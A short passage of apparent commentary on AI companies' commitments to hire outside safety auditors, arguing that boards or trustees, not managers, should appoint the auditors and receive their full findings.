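Directors at all of these companies may soon have another way to learn about dangers. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

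How much the safety auditors help directors will depend largely on who hires them and who reads their findings first. American law makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring and overseeing its financial auditors, so managers can't simply dismiss an auditor who finds a problem. If managers choose the safety auditors and summarise their reports, directors could end up relying on an inaccurate summary, as directors at the Countess of Chester Hospital did when an executive summarised an outside review.

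Anthropic could build on its existing rules, under which the trustees approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It could let the trustees approve the new auditors too, and have the auditors send their full findings to the trustees, the safety and risk committee, and managers at the same time. The auditors would also need access to models during development, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests.
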